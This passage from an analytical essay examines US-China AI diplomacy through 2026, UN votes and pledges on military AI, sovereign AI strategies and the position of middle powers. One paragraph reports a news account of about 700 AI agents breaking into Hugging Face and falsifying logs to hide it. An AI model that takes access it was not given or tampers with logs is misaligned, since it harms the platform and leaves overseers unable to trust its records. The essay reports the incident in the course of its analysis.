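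Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and that they showed little interest. The change of government in Washington explains this, as liberal theory would predict, and nothing China did in those weeks does. Sullivan has a stake in this account because the dialogue was his own work, but Trump's officials did let the talks lapse for more than a year.

### Mythos and the return to talks

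American officials took up the idea again in the spring of 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. They told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the discussions. A senior official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those the two countries have on other sensitive matters.

This is the clearest case of learning in the record. The same president, facing the same rival, became interested in something he had neglected after learning that a model could break into banks and government databases. That discovery also led his officials to draft the order on testing models before release. But they valued a lead as much as before. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because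 they saw a winner-take-all race.

Mythos could have given Beijing a reason to want AI rules in two ways. It may have taught Chinese officials that advanced AI was more dangerous than they had thought, or shown them that China was far enough behind to benefit from rules that would slow the leader. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". He doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. The newspaper notes a wider American suspicion that China tends to win concessions in negotiations by claiming to be behind, as many in Washington now think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. This suspicion applies the deterrence model to diplomacy and makes Chinese support for safety rules look like a tactic.

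The two governments held their first dialogue on AI under this administration in September, during a round of trade negotiations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson placed it under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who manage the economic relationship, had met to create it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. We would expect this from Allison's Model II, because governments tend to hand a new problem to officials who are already meeting.

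Xi came to Washington later that month. As Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same commitments but uses the term "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use the new term.

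The presidents' public positions were almost the reverse of what their delegations had argued in Geneva two years earlier. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. This reversal is hard to explain if each country has a fixed attitude to AI risk. Relative power explains part of it, since the country that is behind has more to gain from limits, but China was also behind at the time of the Geneva talks. Either Chinese leaders had come to take the danger more seriously, or they had noticed that Trump's dislike of regulation let them call for caution without having to act on it.

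Signing up to a hotline is weak evidence of good intentions. If a racing government would agree to one with probability 0.8 and a restrained government with probability 0.9, agreement lowers the estimated probability that a government is racing from 0.56 to only about 0.53. A hotline is valuable because of how it can be used after an accident. Suppose an AI agent from one country shuts down a hospital in the other, and that in any year a hostile government would cause such an event with probability 0.2 and a peaceful one, by mistake, with probability 0.05. A victim that had put the chance of hostility at 0.3 should now put it at 0.63. If the other government then calls with technical logs showing that a test went wrong, and a hostile government could fake such logs for only a quarter of its attacks, the estimate returns to 0.3.

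VOA reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. When agents tamper with logs, the explanation is harder to believe and the call is less useful. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He expects an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country to be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm.

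Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, but he still saw the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

### Shenzhen

Bessent announced the most far-reaching commitment on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear understanding.

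The evidence for it is weaker, however. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from a Czech news site, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's report does not mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

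Monitoring would be difficult even with a signed agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but after they left, an army could change a weapon's software so that it no longer waited for a person's approval. A requirement for human involvement could also be met by a commander who has only three seconds to accept a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations.

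If the two presidents did agree, they may have had the same reason as in Lima. A leader who wants to keep control of his own army does not want software to start a war for him, whatever he thinks of his rival. That reason is strongest for major operations and weakest for shooting down a drone, where speed matters most and an army that kept humans involved could lose to one that did not. The scope of any written version would therefore depend largely on how it defined "major", the word Bessent used.

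Bessent himself denied that the understanding affected the competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, Mint reports, but at the summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The statements are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies. Neither suggests that he had begun to value joint restraint more than staying ahead.

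*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport and the two men embraced, even though China's foreign and commerce ministries had already objected to the new American rule on rented chips. It was the first time Xi had welcomed a foreign leader at the airport since taking power. The simplest spiral model would predict a colder reception. Beijing may have judged that the rule did it little harm, or that the trade truce mattered more than a protest. It may also have seen the rule as another result of an American quarrel over Nvidia and Megaspeed, and so as weak evidence of Trump's intentions.

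So far the talks have produced a shared list of dangers and a promise to communicate by phone. Neither government has accepted a limit on training AI models, let in an inspector or given up a system it wanted. The two governments did learn after Mythos, but more about what AI can do than about what the other country wants.

Xi and Trump could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing if they meet in Miami as planned. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, Ng notes, and the dialogue on AI grew out of the trade negotiations. If the truce lapsed and the two governments kept reporting AI incidents to each other, that would show they valued the channel for itself rather than as part of a trade bargain.

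## What votes, pledges and AI strategies show across countries

So much changed at once in Washington and Beijing that it is hard to isolate the cause of any one decision. Comparing records from many states makes this easier. If dozens of governments change their votes when a text is reworded, the new wording is the likely reason. A change by one government but not by similar ones probably has a domestic cause.

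### Working out a position from votes

Each of the 193 members of the United Nations General Assembly has one vote, and most of the resolutions they vote on are non-binding. Political scientists used to estimate how similar two states' preferences were by counting how often they voted the same way, but this can mislead when the mix of subjects changes. Suppose two states always disagree about the Middle East and always agree about development aid. In a year with ten votes on each subject, they agree half the time. If the next year has fifteen votes on the Middle East and five on aid, they agree only a quarter of the time, though neither state's preferences have changed.

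Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, avoid this by giving each state a point on a line for each year from 1946 to 2012. They interpret the point as the state's position towards the liberal international order led by the United States. Most points fall between −2 and 2. Each resolution has two cut-points on the same line, which separate the states likely to vote no, abstain or vote yes. Votes are partly unpredictable, especially when a state is close to a cut-point, so they estimate the points and cut-points that best fit the whole voting record.

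Suppose a resolution has cut-points at 0 and 0.5. States to the right of both tend to vote yes, and states between them tend to abstain, so a state at 0.7 votes yes. The next year the sponsors write a more demanding text with cut-points at 0.5 and 1, and the same state abstains although its position hasn't changed. To distinguish a change in the text from a change in the state's position, the researchers use resolutions that return each year with the same content, and hold their cut-points constant. If the state still votes yes on those, the new text explains its abstention. If it starts abstaining on them too, while other states vote as before, its position has changed.

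Bailey and colleagues report that their estimates distinguish real shifts in foreign policy from noise better than earlier measures, and depend less on the Assembly's agenda. The record contains both long stability and sharp breaks. The United States and the Soviet Union were at opposite ends of the scale throughout the Cold War, but by 1992 Russia was between New Zealand and Japan, according to Game Theory 101's *How have ideological differences in the General Assembly evolved over time?* It has since drifted away. Russia's government, its power and its official account of itself all changed at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the jump which change mattered most.

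Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll studied changes of leader more directly in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015). They found that, mainly in non-democracies, a state's UN votes shift more when a new leader relies on different social groups than the previous one did. This fits Moravcsik's view that a state's aims last as long as the same groups prevail. It also suggests that elections in democracies should usually bring little change in foreign policy, which makes a sudden American reversal more notable.

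A state's point on the line does not explain why the state is there. The estimates correlate strongly with how liberal a country is, but Lees (2023), in *The endurance of the G77 in international relations*, disputes that the developing countries of the Group of 77 vote against the American-led order because they are undemocratic. The points also summarise votes on dozens of subjects, so they are weak evidence of what a government wants from AI.

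### What a vote can hide

Governments sometimes vote with a regional bloc or in return for a favour, and a non-binding resolution commits them to little. Vote totals also depend on attendance. In November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and in which every member can also vote, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision) by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, the United Nations reported. In December the full Assembly adopted it by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Support fell by 12 votes in seven weeks, but ten fewer states voted, so few states need have changed position. UC Merced's *Using Committee Amendments to Improve Estimates of State Foreign Policy Preferences* (2024) summarises research showing that the preferences states reveal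 in a vote depend on the voting procedure.

A state may vote for a text that it has already weakened. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons won 166 votes, but it did not launch treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch notes that this was because the United States and a few other countries had vigorously opposed launching them.

A state can also vote against a resolution it partly agrees with. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three had promised in a joint 2022 paper to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the resolution's reference to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, or to the Assembly telling them what to do, so their votes are not evidence that they oppose human control.

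### Votes on military AI

The resolutions on autonomous weapons became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked for a report, and in 2024 it set up consultations open to every member. In 2025 it urged the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". A separate series of resolutions, begun in 2024, covers military AI in general.

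The table combines the 2023 committee vote with later votes in the full Assembly, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) and earlier United Nations reports. Bold marks a reversal.

| | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 |
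|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Not against | **Against** | **Against** (for in 2024) | Against |
| China | Abstained | Not against | Abstained | For | Not against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain and France | For | Not against | For | For | Against |
| South Korea | For | Not against | For | For | Not against |
| India | Against | **Not against** | For | For | Not against |
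| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | Not against | **For** | For | Not against |

The UN reports list the states that opposed a resolution and sometimes those that abstained. "For" means a state was on neither list, so it voted yes or was one of the 16 members that did not vote. "Not against" means the report listed only the opponents and the state was not among them, so it may have abstained.

The United States shows the clearest reversal. It voted against a UN resolution on military AI after voting for a similar one in 2024, as Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A change of agenda does not explain this well, because the resolutions were similar and Britain, France and South Korea did not vote no. Capability does not explain much either, since the United States led in AI in both years. The government had changed, and its delegation now said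 that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. Klare connects this to Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance.

However, Biden's diplomats had also resisted a binding treaty. Both administrations wanted to keep the United States free to develop these weapons, but they disagreed about whether joining a worldwide discussion of rules threatened that freedom. Trump's government had changed its view of the UN as well as of AI. On the day of the AI votes, it also opposed a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. Only Israel joined it in voting against the resolution, while 177 states voted in favor.

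India's change looks more like the result of a change in the agenda. Its government stayed the same, and its diplomats had long argued that the CCW was the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. The 2023 resolution opened a new track in the General Assembly, whereas the 2025 one urged the CCW to finish its work. The later text could have been closer to India's existing position. This explanation does not fit the United Arab Emirates, which abstained on a mild resolution and apparently supported a more demanding one under the same ruler. The stronger wording would have made its support less likely.

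Some votes on AI probably follow alliances. North Korea abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2024, a few months after signing a defence pact with Russia. Israel moved from abstention to opposition by 2025, when the United States also moved to opposition. Argentina neither abstained nor voted against in 2023, but in 2025 it abstained and voted against the resolution on nuclear command. President Javier Milei, an admirer of Trump, had taken office in between. Argentina also joined only the United States and Israel in voting against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Its votes on AI therefore seem to reflect a change in alignment, and there is no sign that it had formed a new interest in the technology.

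Little of this shows in the vote totals, which barely changed even though the most powerful state switched sides. In the First Committee, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) counted 161 votes in favour of the second resolution on autonomous weapons, and the campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) counted 156 for the third. Its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a figure of 163 for the latest.

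### Pledges outside the UN

Governments have also signed voluntary pledges on military AI, at three summits on "responsible AI in the military domain" and in a declaration that the United States launched in 2023. The declaration's signatories pledge, among other things, to keep military AI within international law and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Bold type again marks a reversal.

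| Pledge | Endorsed by | United States | China | Britain, France and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | **No** | No | Yes |

China endorsed the summit document in The Hague but not the one in Seoul, though Xi was in charge both times. China's AI had improved between the summits, but the Seoul text was also more specific and called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Beijing cannot have objected strongly to that idea, because Xi accepted it in his understanding with Biden two months later. He may have preferred to make such a commitment directly to the American president instead of signing a document at a summit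 hosted by an American ally. If so, China's aim stayed the same, but it also cared about who was asking and who would get the credit.

The American refusal to sign in A Coruña followed the change of government, as the votes in New York did. Reuters reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments there as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but afraid of falling behind their adversaries. Yet 35 governments, including Ukraine's, signed. Signing carried little risk for them, because the document was not binding and did not limit what they could develop.

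States had more at stake at the CCW conference in Geneva in November 2026, where delegates were deciding whether to start negotiating binding rules. In September, 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Around 100 countries supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Because the CCW works by consensus, the delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The objectors' refusal is better evidence of their interests than an Assembly vote because it blocked something most other states wanted.

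Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A theory based only on military need would not predict this, because Ukraine depends on drones to fight a larger army. But Ukraine could expect Russia to block the protocol, so supporting it had no downside and drew attention to Russia's refusal.

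### When one line is not enough

The line on which Bailey and colleagues place countries does not fit these votes well. The United States is near one end, European countries are closer to the middle, and Russia is further along. On military AI, the United States and Russia vote no while most of Europe votes yes, so no single point on the line can divide the yes votes from the no votes.

Votes on civilian AI divide the same countries differently. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the non-military use of AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected to the draft, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. The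 draft, which Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-wrote, calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. Russia therefore supports international principles for civilian AI, where its industry is weak, but resists them for the AI weapons it is using in a war.

Researchers would need at least a second dimension to measure states' attitudes to AI from UN General Assembly votes. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) analyses the Assembly's votes in general this way. There are only a handful of resolutions on AI so far, so an estimate for AI alone would be very uncertain.

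### Sovereign AI

National strategies show more about what governments will fund than votes do, since votes record what governments say to each other. Many strategies now promise "sovereign AI", usually meaning the ability to develop and run AI with computing power, data, models and staff under the country's own control. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) calls the phrase a "fuzzy political term of art" for not becoming an economic hostage. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has promoted sovereign AI enthusiastically, since every country that wants its own AI has to buy chips.

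A government might pay for sovereign AI as insurance, or because it values national ownership for its own sake. Let c be the extra cost of a domestic system over a foreign one, q the chance that the foreign supplier cuts off access, K the damage that would do, and v the value of ownership. The government builds its own system if qK + v is greater than c. If c is 10 and K is 50, insurance alone justifies the cost when q is above 20 per cent. A government that builds when it thinks q is only 10 per cent must value ownership at more than 5. Resources affect c and K, national self-image affects v, and suppliers' behaviour affects q.

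American policy has given other governments, such as South Korea's, good reason to raise q. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, reports that more than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while it depends on the United States for security. When Washington restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, South Korea obtained waivers so that Samsung and SK Hynix could keep supplying their Chinese factories. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. South Korea also set up a 100 trillion won fund and backed domestic companies such as LG AI Research and Naver to build their own models. Tran calls its approach to the two powers "delay and hedging", and argues that it is rational for a country that either power could punish.

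Singapore, with undersea cables, data centres and trusted regulators but no large chip industry to protect, works with both powers on selected projects and offers standards that others can adopt. India presents itself as a voice for developing countries under the slogan "AI for All". Tran claims that India's presidency of the G20 in 2023 changed other governments' preferences by making development a central theme. That would be evidence for constructivism, but Tran bases the claim on similar language in later documents, and governments may adopt a phrase to win India's agreement without wanting anything new. Tran does not assume that the three countries' conduct reflects deliberate strategies, so the cases show that conduct fits a country's position but not that officials reasoned from that position.

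France and Britain are a better test of self-image because they are unusually alike. They have similar populations and economies, nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, and they voted the same way in every column above. Their AI strategies still differ in emphasis. French governments have treated dependence on American and Chinese technology as a loss of sovereignty since a 2018 report by the mathematician Cédric Villani, and they promote the French developer Mistral as a national champion. Britain's 2025 action plan says the country should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", but its governments have been more comfortable pursuing this through partnerships with American companies. When France hosted an AI summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration, which China and India signed. The British government said the text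 offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

The contrast between France and Britain is older than AI. France makes its own nuclear missiles, while Britain uses American ones. This suggests that France places a higher v on independence, or has long put q higher. But the two countries' resources also differ. France has plentiful nuclear electricity for data centres, and Britain's most famous AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Even France relies on foreign capital, since the United Arab Emirates promised tens of billions of euros for a data centre campus there.

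The Emirates have money and energy, but few citizens and no advanced chip industry. In 2017 they appointed a minister for AI and adopted a strategy to become a world leader by 2031, long before any Emirati company had a notable model. A government that wants income after oil could have invested in many other industries, so the wish to be seen as a modern, pioneering state probably influenced the choice of AI. The lack of a chip industry shaped how the Emirates pursued this aim. The Emirati AI company G42 gave up its Chinese equipment and investments to secure access to American chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

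Across the six countries, resources explain the form of a strategy better than its ambition. South Korea's chip exports, India's engineers and the Emirates' energy help explain what each country does. They do not explain why the Emirates aspired to lead when other small, rich countries did not, or why France puts more weight than Britain on owning the technology it uses.

### Should middle powers choose a side?

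The Bennett School of Public Policy essay argues that talk of an AI race harms middle powers, countries that are neither superpowers nor poor, because it makes their interest in AI look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so every country has to depend on others, and a government does better to identify its own weaknesses and strengths. Vietnam, for example, supports its own technology company, FPT, and research on local language models while welcoming foreign partners.

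The essay adds that Britain has chosen to promote the AI industry while signalling that it will enforce competition law less vigorously against the dominant technology companies, which makes it harder for British firms to grow. A country whose ministries pursue conflicting policies may not have a single interest for the race metaphor to distort.

In the same collection, Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real geopolitical need does. The collection warns that talk of a race may become self-fulfilling by narrowing the choices that governments consider. If that happened to middle powers, the superpowers' behaviour and rhetoric would have changed their aims, as Wendt would expect.

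AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that middle powers may have to choose a side because they control neither the chips nor the best models. If the superpowers come to treat AI mainly as a weapon and share it only with a trusted circle, a middle power must "pick a patron". It must make itself hard to replace and prove that it can guard the technology against theft and smuggling, or it will be left with outdated systems. If the superpowers treat AI more like oil, a middle power needs only something to sell and can deal with both. The choice is hardest if Washington restricts its best models while Beijing gives cheaper ones away, because a country that chose China's might later need the American ones for its security.

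The two arguments mostly disagree about the future, and each could be right under different conditions. If open models stay about half a year behind the best closed ones, the delay does little harm to a neutral country's hospitals and factories, but it might do great harm in a cyberwar. Middle powers also have some leverage, since a superpower that treats its partners harshly may drive them to its rival.

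Evidence since 2025 suggests that loyalty to the United States does not secure a country's access to advanced chips. The Biden administration's diffusion rule placed South Korea in its most trusted group in January 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later. Good relations with both the United States and China have not guaranteed access either. The United States tightened its controls in November 2026, and exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore.
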